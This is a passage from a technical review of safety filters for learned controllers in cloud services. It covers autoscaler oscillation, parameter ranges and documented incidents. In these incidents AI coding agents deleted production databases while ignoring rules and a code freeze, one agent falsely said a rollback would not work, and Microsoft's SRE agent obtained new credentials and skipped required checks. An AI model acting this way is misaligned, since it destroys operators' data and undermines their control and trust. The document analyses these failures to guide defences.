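|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Cut 20% | 800 | 75% busy | 60% busy |
| 30 s | Cut 20% | 640 | 94% busy | 60% busy |
| 60 s | Cut 20% | 512 | Overloaded | 60% busy |
| 90 s | Cut 20% | 410 | Overloaded | 60% busy |
| 120 s | None | 410 | Overloaded | 75% busy |
| 150 s | None | 410 | Overloaded | 94% busy |
| 180 s | Raise 25% | 512 | Overloaded | Overloaded |

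The controller makes four cuts before the first one shows in the telemetry, and together they leave

$$0.8^4 = 0.41,$$

or 41% of the original capacity. Any one of these cuts would have been harmless by itself. Even when the controller stops cutting, the telemetry shows a healthy service for another minute. By the time the overload becomes visible, almost 20,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 48 seconds.

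In general, if a controller can make $n$ cuts of a fraction $c$ within the delay, it can reduce capacity to $(1-c)^n$ of its starting value. To stay above 60% after four cuts, each must be smaller than 12%. A step limit (the largest change a controller may make in one action or within a stated period) therefore needs to restrict the total change over the whole delay. For example, VERA's limit of 10% per action, at one action every two seconds, allows a memory limit to fall by more than half in 14 seconds.

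The Kubernetes autoscaler's five-minute rule for scaling down avoids most of this problem. If the autoscaler computes 8 replicas from stale measurements, and then 7 from the same measurements, it stays at 8 until five minutes have passed. A learned controller needs an equivalent safeguard or must account for the cuts it has already ordered.

### Oscillation

The same delay causes the controller to add too much capacity. In the example, it begins adding capacity at 180 seconds and clears the queue at about 305 seconds, but the telemetry keeps showing an overload for two more minutes. By then, the controller has raised capacity to about 3,050 requests per second, five times the load. It then starts cutting and goes too far again. The cycle repeats every ten minutes, and the service is overloaded for about four of those minutes, although the load never changes.

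Oscillation can also arise when capacity disappears faster than it returns. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used an internal report to study an incident at a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Servers sent it regular signals, called heartbeats, to confirm that they were working. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

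After several servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed and put them to sleep almost immediately, but their replacements took much longer to wake. The remaining servers became even busier and missed more heartbeats. When the replacements arrived, they were overloaded too, and the number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered.

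The cluster manager followed fixed rules, not learned ones. It removed servers before their replacements were ready, and a learned controller could make the same mistake. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a version that delays each sleep command by more than a server's wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. They proved that this version always returns to the required number of servers after a temporary shock. The proof assumes that commands arrive reliably and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, so a service with a large backlog would need a longer delay. A filter can likewise hold back a removal until the replacement is serving requests.

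### A shield that keeps a backlog drainable

A controller that cannot detect when a backlog has become impossible to clear may keep making it worse. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated cloud that rents graphics processors (GPUs) to many customers. At each step, the controller sets a price and a target number of GPUs. Customers adjust their demand immediately, but new GPUs become available gradually.

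Some tenants submit less work when delays grow, which helps the backlog to clear. Others ignore delay and respond only to price. In the simulation they make up half of the tenants, and their demand remains however long the queue becomes. The backlog can drain from a high level only if

$$\Lambda_0(P) < S\mu,$$

where $\Lambda_0(P)$ is the demand that ignores delay at price $P$, $S$ is the number of active GPUs, and $\mu$ is the work each can do per step. In the study's setup, $\mu$ is 0.8, and at a price of 2 the remaining demand is 2.3. Four GPUs can process 3.2, so the backlog drains. Two can process only 1.6, so the backlog grows by at least 0.7 per step, and waiting never solves the problem.

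Yan and colleagues built this condition, with a 5% margin, into a shield. The shield counts only GPUs that are active now and will remain active in the next step, so it does not allow a low price based on GPUs that are still starting up. If an action is unsafe, the shield raises the price just enough to satisfy the condition. If no permitted price is high enough, it sets the maximum price and requests the maximum number of GPUs.

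The researchers trained Q-learning controllers with and without the shield for 8,000 episodes of 200 steps. The shield reduced the number of unsafe steps to zero, largely because a step counts as unsafe if it violates the condition the shield enforces. A more informative measure is the number of crashes, meaning episodes in which the backlog reached its cap, which fell sharply. The average return was 339.04 with the shield and 30.64 without it. Blocking dangerous actions improved performance, probably because the controller spent less of its training in states it couldn't recover from.

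Yan and colleagues also took controllers trained under steady demand and, for 30 steps, tripled the value all tenants placed on computing. Ignoring delay, this raises demand at a price of 2 from 2.3 to 7.9, more than twice what four GPUs can process. The unshielded controller kept prices too low, and its backlog climbed towards the cap. The shielded controller raised prices, kept the backlog bounded and returned to normal after the burst.

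The researchers gave the shield the tenants' new values as soon as they changed, which was an important advantage in this test. With the old values and four active GPUs, the shield would still have approved a price of 2. An operator would have to detect such a change from live data, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly that could happen. The guarantee also assumes that demand and service speed don't vary randomly.

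Most autoscalers cannot raise prices to discourage demand, so the ticket service would need enough replicas to handle all the requests that arrive during a delay, including retries, or would have to turn some users away. Even then, the condition only ensures that a backlog eventually clears, and users may wait far longer than the SLO allows.

### Google's outage of December 2020

On 14 December 2020, an automated system at Google cut the storage quota of the service that identifies users, which appeared to be unused. Gmail, YouTube, Calendar and many other products failed for 47 minutes. The system followed programmed rules, and Google did not mention a learned policy in its explanation, but a learned controller could take the same action.

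According to Google's incident report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, Google registered its User ID Service with a new quota system in October but left parts of the old one in place. The old parts wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed enforcement, but when it ended, the new system reduced the quota to match the reported usage.

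The cut stopped the User ID Service's database from writing new data, whereas a shortage of processor time would have slowed the service gradually. For security reasons, the service rejects requests when it detects that its data are out of date, so Google could no longer confirm who its users were. At the height of the outage, nearly all requests that required a login failed.

GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident record from a software company that depends on Google's cloud, includes a timeline from Google's report. The quota reduction took effect at 11:43 UTC. Engineers identified the cause and a possible fix at 12:08, switched off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22, and switched it off everywhere at 12:27. Error rates were back to normal at 12:33. GitLab's staff could not file a support ticket with Google during the outage, because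 the ticket system needed the login service that the outage had affected.

Google already had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case of a single service with a reported load of zero. A minimum quota that did not depend on reported usage could have left the database enough storage to keep writing. Limiting the size of each cut would have given engineers more time, but the system could have kept cutting to the same result while reported usage stayed at zero.

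In 2021, an automated system at Google caused a significant outage by cutting a critical service's quota too deeply, according to an article by Google engineers for USENIX. The system reduced the quotas of services that consistently used less than their allocation. It received a usage figure for the critical service that was too low, so it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone that the cut was pending.

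## Restarting, reconfiguring and deleting live services

A cut harms a service by leaving it with too little capacity. Other actions do harm while the controller is carrying them out, even if the new setting is better than the old one. Suppose a learned controller finds a memory setting that would spare the ticket service 600 slow requests an hour, but the replicas have to restart to use it. If all 10 restart at once and take 60 seconds to come back, the service loses

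$$600 \times 60 = 36{,}000 \ \text{requests}.$$

If a lost request counts the same as a slow one, the new setting takes 60 hours to make up for the restart. A controller that picks a new setting every day never keeps one that long. In general, a change with a one-time loss of $K$ and a gain of $b$ per hour is worthwhile only if the setting stays in place for more than $K/b$ hours. A reward that scores only the current setting leaves out $K$. Giving $K$ a very small weight has much the same effect, as the constant reconfigurations in Khilji and colleagues' tests showed.

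### Restarts and dropped connections

Restarting one replica at a time takes ten minutes and leaves nine running. They can serve 900 requests per second, so a load of 600 keeps them 67% busy and users notice little. With $N$ replicas that each serve $c$ requests per second, the number $k$ that can be down together under a load $L$ must satisfy

$$(N-k)\,c > L.$$

For the ticket service, $k$ can be at most 3, which leaves capacity for 700. If a learned controller has cut the service to 7 replicas, $k$ is zero, because restarting even one leaves capacity for exactly 600, and any queue that forms will not clear. The controller then has to add a replica before it can safely restart one, so it loses part of its saving whenever it changes a setting.

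Even a single restart can break requests that are in progress. Each of the 10 replicas receives 60 requests per second, so if a request takes 50 milliseconds, about three are in progress at any moment. If one of them is a payment, the customer cannot tell whether the charge went through and tries again, and the service may charge twice unless it recognises the duplicate. The usual precaution is draining, in which the system stops sending new requests to a replica and waits for the current ones to finish before stopping it.

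Draining works less well for connections that stay open a long time. Suppose 20,000 people are waiting in an online queue for concert tickets, each with an open connection. Restarting every replica at once makes all 20,000 people reconnect together, on top of the ordinary load. If the service can handle 400 requests per second beyond that load, reconnecting everyone takes at least 50 seconds. Restarting one of the ten replicas disconnects only 2,000 people, and the other nine can reconnect them in about seven seconds.

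### Emptied caches

A restart can also wipe a cache, a store of recent answers that saves the service from asking its database again. The share of requests the cache can answer is its hit rate, $h$, and the database receives the rest:

$$\text{database load} = (1-h)\,L.$$

At a cache hit rate of 90%, the ticket service passes 60 of its 600 requests per second to its database. If a controller empties the cache, the database suddenly receives all 600. For a hit rate of $h$, the load grows by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, which is 10 here and would be 100 at a hit rate of 99%. A higher hit rate also gives the operator less reason to buy a database that could handle the full load.

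If the database can answer 200 requests per second, it falls behind by 400 a second at first. The cache refills only from the database's answers. If those answers arrive after the callers have given up, the cache may stay empty and keep the database overloaded, much as retries can.

Restarting replicas one by one helps only if the controller waits long enough between restarts. Suppose each replica has its own cache. With one empty cache out of ten, the database load is about 114 requests per second. With three it is

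$$3 \times 60 + 7 \times 6 = 222,$$

which is more than the database can handle. If the caches take five minutes to refill and the controller restarts a replica every minute, the database becomes overloaded soon after the third replica returns. The service has had capacity for at least 900 requests per second throughout, so a filter that counts replicas would have approved every step. It also has to check the database load or the hit rate before it allows the next restart.

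### Moving data and half-completed rollouts

Replicas of a web service are quick to add because they hold little data of their own, but a new database server first needs a copy of its share of the records. Copying 500 GB at 100 MB per second takes 83 minutes, and the copying competes with users' queries for disk and network. The new server helps only once the copy is complete, so a controller that scores each action by the next few minutes counts the slowdown but not the benefit. If it makes a decision every 30 seconds, it can cancel the copy at any of more than 160 points before the copy finishes. Cancelling after ten minutes wastes 60 GB of copying and leaves the service with no added capacity to make up for the slowdown.

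A rollout, the gradual replacement of one release by another, creates a different problem, because for a while both releases run side by side. Suppose 4 of the 10 ticket replicas run a new release that stores reservations in a format the old release cannot read. A purchase takes two requests, one to reserve a seat and one to pay, and each goes to a random replica. A purchase fails if the customer reserves on the new release and pays on the old one, which happens with probability

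$$0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

Nearly a quarter of purchases fail, though each release works correctly by itself. A controller that pauses the rollout when it detects the errors keeps the service in this state. Rolling back only partly repairs it, because the old release still can't read the reservations that the new one has stored. Engineers can prevent this by first installing a release that reads both formats. A safety filter has to check that every intermediate state is safe, as well as the final one, because the controller may have to stop in any of them.

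### How far an action can be undone

The harm from a mistaken action depends on how long it lasts and on what remains lost afterwards. As a rough formula,

$$H = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}}) + D,$$

where $r$ is the rate of harm while the mistake lasts, the two times are how long people take to notice it and to undo it, and $D$ is the damage that undoing cannot repair. The table orders actions on the ticket service roughly by how hard they are to take back.

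| Action | Way back | Typical time | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change which replicas receive traffic | Restore the old route | Seconds | Requests that failed meanwhile |
| Remove replicas | Start new ones | Minutes | Requests that failed, and the caches |
| Restart replicas | None, but they come back by themselves | A minute, longer with caches | Requests in progress and data held only in memory |
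| Install a new release | Reinstall the old one | Ten minutes or more | Data the old release cannot read |
| Move the database | Copy it back | Hours | Often nothing, though the service is slower meanwhile |
| Delete the database | Restore a backup | Hours or days, if a backup exists | Everything written since the backup |

If a bad route loses 60 requests per second and the operator needs two minutes to notice it and ten seconds to reverse it, 7,800 requests fail. If the controller deletes a database that records two sales per second and the latest backup is 15 hours old, the records of 108,000 sales are lost, no matter how quickly the operator reacts.

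How hard a deletion is to undo depends on the infrastructure. If a storage service hides deleted data for two days before erasing it, an operator can undo the deletion during that time almost as easily as a routing change. A backup helps only if it survives the deletion and someone can restore it. The Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a whole season because its backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The producers had to edit the season again from raw footage.

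Trial and error is unusable when a single mistake can't be undone, because the controller has to make the mistake to learn that it is bad. If the exploring controller described earlier had a sixth action, "delete the database", and explored only 1% of the time, it would still choose deletion at random almost five times a day. The first deletion would come after about five hours on average.

A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety unless it is very long. An operator needs about 30,000 uses without a loss to show with 95% confidence that an action destroys data less than once in 10,000 uses (in general, $3/p$ uses for a risk of $p$). Small risks also add up. If a filter accepts a 0.1% chance of permanent loss per action, the chance of at least one loss over 1,000 actions is 63%.

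The knowledge therefore has to come from a rule or model that exists before the controller acts. Pranger and Könighofer computed the risk of every action in their two simulated worlds beforehand and hid the unsafe ones from the learner. They set the risk threshold at 1% or 0.1% in the world with lava, where a few violations still occurred. They set it to zero in the world with a patrolling adversary and assumed the adversary would make the worst possible moves. A zero threshold suits deletion better, since forbidding deletion outright doesn't hinder an autoscaler.

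### Language-model agents with operator rights

The best-documented recent losses involve language-model agents. A large language model generates a command, and a program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next command. The agent is a learned controller because its policy comes from training, but it has no fixed list of actions. It can issue any command its credentials permit, and companies often give it the same credentials as their engineers.

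Because these agents don't explore by picking commands at random, their harmful commands usually come from a false assumption about the system. Operators try to prevent such commands with written instructions. Like a penalty in a reward function, an instruction makes a harmful command less likely but cannot stop the system from executing it.

Repair work seems to be especially risky. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas, who confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical, and more than 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up. When something is broken, an agent has a reason to make changes but doesn't fully know which parts of the system depend on each other.

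### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests.

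The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one command, Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume, which held production data, was gone.

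When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate. The commands it ran are better evidence. They show that the agent deleted a volume without first checking which environment used it. Under both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules, the agent was supposed to avoid destructive commands that nobody had requested.

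According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports differ on whether PocketOS got all its data back. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. This matches Crane's first post, written when Railway still could not say, after more than 30 hours, whether recovery was possible. Crane later announced, on 27 April, that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud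 Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab explains that the command had also marked the ordinary backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable to the customer.

The lasting damage was therefore several days of disruption. But PocketOS got its data back thanks to copies it did not control and apparently didn't know it could count on.

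Two checks were missing, the first of which was a delay. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to the backups. With that delay, the same command would have caused an outage that someone could end in minutes.

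The second missing check is a limit on what the token can do. Crane complains that every Railway token has full rights. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but that Railway's process for creating them did not make this choice clear. A token limited to the staging environment could not have touched production. However, Crane needed to manage domains, presumably on the live service, and a token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume. Crane also asked for tokens limited by operation, which would have allowed domain changes without allowing volume deletion.

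### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services customers lost access to a tool for viewing their spending for 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, although they normally would for such a change.

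In a published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no enquiries from customers. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon said in its reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

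The two accounts differ in tone, but in both the agent was able to do something its operator shouldn't have been able to do alone. A second person's approval could have stopped the deletion, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A role with narrower permissions would have stopped it without relying on anyone to notice the problem.

Deleting an environment before recreating it leaves users without the service until the new one works. If the agent had built the new environment first, switched traffic to it and kept the old one for a few days, a failed rebuild would have wasted only time and hardware.

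### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing it in July 2025 and had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day of the test, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

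The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. After an incident, people should therefore check the state of the system directly instead of relying on the account of the controller that damaged it.

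The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. To enforce it, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to write to the database. The agent could also reach production data while doing development work, which a more basic check would have prevented. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development and production databases and working on a planning-only mode.

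According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits only the development database. This protects live data from mistaken commands during development. However, publishing the app applies changes in the database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database, so a user who publishes without checking could lose a table. Replit also automatically saves snapshots of the project, including connected databases, as the agent works, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

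### Access rights, infrastructure and the model

Many engineers blame such losses more on poor access control than on the model. The backup specialists who host the podcast *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault* accept that the model broke the rules it was given at PocketOS, but they give more weight to credentials kept in a plain text file, a token with excessive and permanent rights, and backups stored on the same volume as the data. Information Age reports that some social media users made a similar criticism of Crane, who answered that the agent had found the access without being given it. In saying so, Crane concedes the main point, because an agent can use any credential it can find.

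Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a deletion command knows why, understands the difference between staging and production, and tends to stop and ask for help after a mistake. An agent, Abdelwahab says, acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift, and it may keep going after making a mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), also warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it.

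The model largely determines how often a bad command occurs, while access rights and infrastructure determine how much damage it does. Operators control access rights and infrastructure far more directly than they control the model. Waiting for better models is also a poor plan on the evidence so far. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that three months after the PocketOS deletion, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

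*ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that configured a shared computer network through interfaces ranging from raw commands to high-level requests. Better interfaces made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they harmed other customers on the network. The network limited the damage by keeping each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistaken configuration could not affect another customer's routes. The pilot had only four runs per interface with faults present, too few to estimate how often agents would cause harm.

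Larger counts come from public incident reports. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, found 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. According to *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, from the Russian news site РИАМО, Cyera reviewed 7,246 reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, and deleted data was the cause in 65 of them. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands.

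Cyera estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and public reports over-represent dramatic losses. The figures also don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without incident. Still, they suggest that deletion should have its own check, since it accounts for nearly half of the cases with actual damage.

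### What Microsoft learned from its Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large services running. After the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft described four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led the company to change the agent's design.

The example closest to the cases above involved a virtual machine. The agent had instructions to deallocate machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware, but only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. No access control would have caught the error, because the agent was allowed to deallocate machines. The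 five checks existed only as instructions to the model, which could substitute a memory for the missing evidence. A few lines of ordinary code outside the agent would have blocked the command by permitting it only when all five checks had passed.

In the other three incidents, the agent got around obstacles in ways nobody had planned for. When its access token expired during an early test, it read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and persuaded a researcher to complete it, which gave the agent new credentials. In another case, it had no tool to read a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a customer's secret credential in a code repository, repeated it in its investigation report and kept a copy in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

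Microsoft concluded that controls belong where the agent cannot read or change them. The model's commands now run in their own small virtual machine, which can reach only approved destinations. The machine never holds a real credential. When a tool needs one, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine exchanges for a short-lived credential that works only once, for one operation at one destination. Under this arrangement, an agent searching the disk at PocketOS would have found no usable token.

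These measures limit how the agent reaches a system, but the virtual machine incident shows that an agent with legitimate access can still take a wrong action. Microsoft's current rule for production lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. If applied to every route into the system, this rule would have stopped the deletions at PocketOS, Amazon and Replit.

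The rule also limits the agent's usefulness, because an engineer who has to approve every step is still operating the system manually. Microsoft names four commands that are hard to classify: restarting an instance, scaling a service, draining a machine of its work and deallocating it. Each can be routine or catastrophic. For the ticket service, restarting one of 10 replicas is harmless when traffic is low, but restarting one of 7 at full load, or one when other replicas have just lost their caches, can start an outage.

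Microsoft is therefore building a guard that scores each proposed action based on the operation, its target, and whether the evidence behind it is current and confirmed. Low-risk actions would go ahead, while those on critical targets or with missing evidence would wait for a person. The company calls the guard the least settled part of its design. Its account is a useful catalogue of failures, but it doesn't show that the new design works because it gives no figures on how often the agent made mistakes before or after the changes.

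The new controls still had gaps. In one case, an external tool server could add capabilities after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. In another, Microsoft found that an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel. PocketOS lost its database through a similar gap, because Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its older interface. A check is harder to bypass if it is attached to the resource itself, as Railway's 48-hour delay now is. The delay applies to every deletion, regardless of who requests it or how.

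## Setting values outside the permitted range

A controller can do serious damage by giving a permitted command with the wrong value. The best evidence comes from database tuners, which are programs that try out settings, measure the results and learn which to try next. In *CATune*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) let a tuner adjust 46 settings of the PostgreSQL database within the ranges given in its documentation. About 35% of the trials crashed the database.

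### How a policy produces an illegal value

The last step of a neural network is often a weighted sum, which can come out as any number. Suppose the ticket service's controller has learned from daytime traffic to set the number of replicas to

$$n = 0.02\,L - 2.$$

This gives 10 replicas at a load of 600 requests per second, but −1 at an overnight load of 50. Exploration can also produce negative counts. If the policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to an intended count of 2, about 2.3% of its proposals are negative, or about 65 a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

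Units are another source of error. PostgreSQL can measure one memory setting in 8 KB pages and another in megabytes, so the number 16,384 means 128 MB for the first and 16 GB for the second. Checking the number alone doesn't show which amount was intended.

Some numbers also have a special meaning. In MySQL, another database, the setting thread_concurrency limits how many threads can work inside the storage engine at once, and 0 means no limit. A statistical model treats 0 and 1 as similar settings, although 1 is the tightest possible limit. In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) found that their tuner, OnlineTune, was prone to this mistake without its hand-written rules, one of which excludes values below half the number of processors.

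Permitted ranges also go out of date. A constant in Linux sets how many requests the system collects before sending them to the disk. Its developer chose 16 in 2011 because it worked in tests, and in 2021 developers raised it to 32. *Xkernel* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a value of 128 made reads from a hard disk 7 times faster and writes 54 times faster in one test, while a value of 1 raised a database's throughput by a fifth on a fast solid-state drive. A permitted range of 16 to 64 would have looked reasonable but excluded both values. An outdated range can also be too wide. If an operator sets a 48 GB memory limit for a service on a 64 GB server and later moves the service to a 32 GB server, the limit no longer stops the service from using all the server's memory.

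Finally, an output can refer to something that doesn't exist. Large servers group their processors into nodes, each with its own nearby memory. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learned scheduler that sends a thread to a node the machine doesn't have, which could happen if the policy was trained on a larger machine. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuner whose language model proposed a Linux setting that the server did not support. A check rejected the setting before it reached the system.

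### Fixed, state-dependent and joint ranges

Ranges differ in what a filter has to know to enforce them. For proposed values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in state $x$, they take three forms:

$$\underbrace{l_i \le a_i \le u_i}_{\text{fixed}} \qquad \underbrace{l_i(x) \le a_i \le u_i(x)}_{\text{state-dependent}} \qquad \underbrace{g(a_1,\dots,a_n,x) \le 0}_{\text{joint}}$$

A fixed range rules out a negative replica count, for example. Other ranges depend on the system's current state. Giving a job 24 GB of memory is fine when the server has 30 GB free but dangerous when it has 20 GB.

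A joint range limits combinations of values that may each be acceptable alone. PostgreSQL, for example, reserves some connections for administrators and will not start unless that number is smaller than the total number of connections. When Lan and colleagues tuned ten settings, 9 of 200 configurations failed to start, all because they broke this rule.

Staying within range is only a minimum requirement, because a cut can satisfy all three kinds of limit and still leave a service with too little capacity for its load.

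### A joint limit on a 64 GB server

Suppose a database server has 64 GB of memory. The controller may set the buffer, a shared cache of data, to at most 48 GB. It may also give each of up to 500 connections at most 64 MB of working memory. If it chooses both maximums, the server needs

$$48 + 500 \times 0.064 = 80 \ \text{GB}.$$

The server fails only when enough connections use their full memory allowance. With 200 connections the total is 60.8 GB, which fits, but with 250 it reaches 64 GB. The setting can therefore pass a test under light traffic and still bring the server down at peak traffic. In an experiment by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, tuning hung the database twice because the memory settings added up to more than the machine had.

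If the operating system needs 8 GB, the filter has to enforce

$$B + n\,w \le 56 \ \text{GB},$$

where $B$ is the buffer, $n$ the number of connections and $w$ the working memory of each. An operator could instead use separate fixed ranges, but they would have to be narrower. Limits of 24 GB and 64 MB are safe for 500 connections, and so are limits of 48 GB and 16 MB. The first pair rules out a large buffer even when connections need little memory, while the second rules out generous working memory even when the buffer is small. A filter that checks the sum allows either.

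The order of changes matters as well. A buffer of 48 GB with 16 MB per connection uses 56 GB in total, as does a buffer of 24 GB with 64 MB. If the controller moves from the first configuration to the second by raising the working memory first, the server temporarily combines the 48 GB buffer with 64 MB per connection, which uses 80 GB. The filter has to make the controller shrink the buffer first and wait until the database has released the memory before raising the working memory.

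### Scaling, clipping, rejecting and falling back

Suppose the buffer is at 40 GB, the limit is 48 GB, and the policy's raw output is 60 GB. A designer can handle this in four ways, each of which can hide something.

| Response | Resulting buffer | What the learner may miss | What the operator may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale every output to fit the range | At most 48 GB | That the edge of the range is a poor choice | That the policy is pushing against the limit |
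| Clip to the nearest limit | 48 GB | That 60 GB and 600 GB are both illegal | That the policy proposed an illegal value |
| Reject | 40 GB, as before | Why nothing changed | That the old setting may no longer suit the load |
| Fall back | The fallback's choice, such as 32 GB | That another controller earned the result | That the policy is broken, because the service runs well |

Scaling usually passes the raw output $z$ through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent:

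$$a = l + \frac{u-l}{2}\,(1 + \tanh z).$$

Passing the controller's raw output $z$ through a scaled tanh function keeps the result within the permitted range, so there is never a violation to log. However, the tanh curve is almost flat near the limits. At $z = 4$ its slope is 0.13% of its slope at $z = 0$, so a learner that adjusts the policy by following this slope moves away from a bad extreme very slowly. Operators can detect this by recording how often the output is near a limit.

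When a filter clips a proposed value to the nearest limit, the learner should record both the proposed value and the one the system used. Otherwise, if it proposes 60 GB and the maximum is 48 GB, it will attribute the performance at 48 GB to 60 GB. Clipping works well when a value is slightly out of range but badly when the value is nonsensical. If a controller sends 40,960 because it counts in megabytes and the interface expects gigabytes, clipping turns an intended 40 GB into 48 GB. Clipping a thread_concurrency of −3 to 0 removes the limit on threads, because 0 means unlimited.

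Clipping each value separately also does not enforce a joint limit. A filter could bring the 80 GB configuration down to 56 GB by cutting the buffer to 24 GB, the working memory to 16 MB or the number of connections to 125. All three options satisfy the limit, but the last rejects 375 connections, so the designer has to decide in advance which value the filter should reduce.

Rejecting is safer for nonsensical values, but it keeps the current setting, which may already be harmful. Suppose the ticket service has 10 replicas and a maximum of 20 when the load rises to 1,200 requests per second. If the controller asks for 24, clipping gives the service 20 replicas, which is plenty, while rejecting leaves it with 10, which is too few. A sensible policy is to clip modest overshoots in simple quantities, reject unknown names and impossible values, and count both clips and rejections. Rejections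 should also include a reason. Yang and colleagues' validator returns the failed checks to the language model, which then revises its proposal.

Saxena and colleagues suggest switching to a known-safe policy when a controller outputs an illegal value. They also discuss logging the violation, which doesn't correct it, and retraining, which takes time. If training credits the fallback's good results to a policy that is still learning, it rewards that policy for proposing illegal values.

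When a limit involves more than one setting, the designer can also have the program choose values in an order that keeps every combination legal. CATune, for example, first chooses PostgreSQL's total number of connections, then picks the reserved number from the values below it. Lan and colleagues compared this with other methods on ten such ordering rules. Of 100 configurations drawn at random from the documented ranges, 99 broke at least one rule. Drawing at random and discarding illegal configurations took 15,992 draws to produce 100 legal ones, while CATune took 100.

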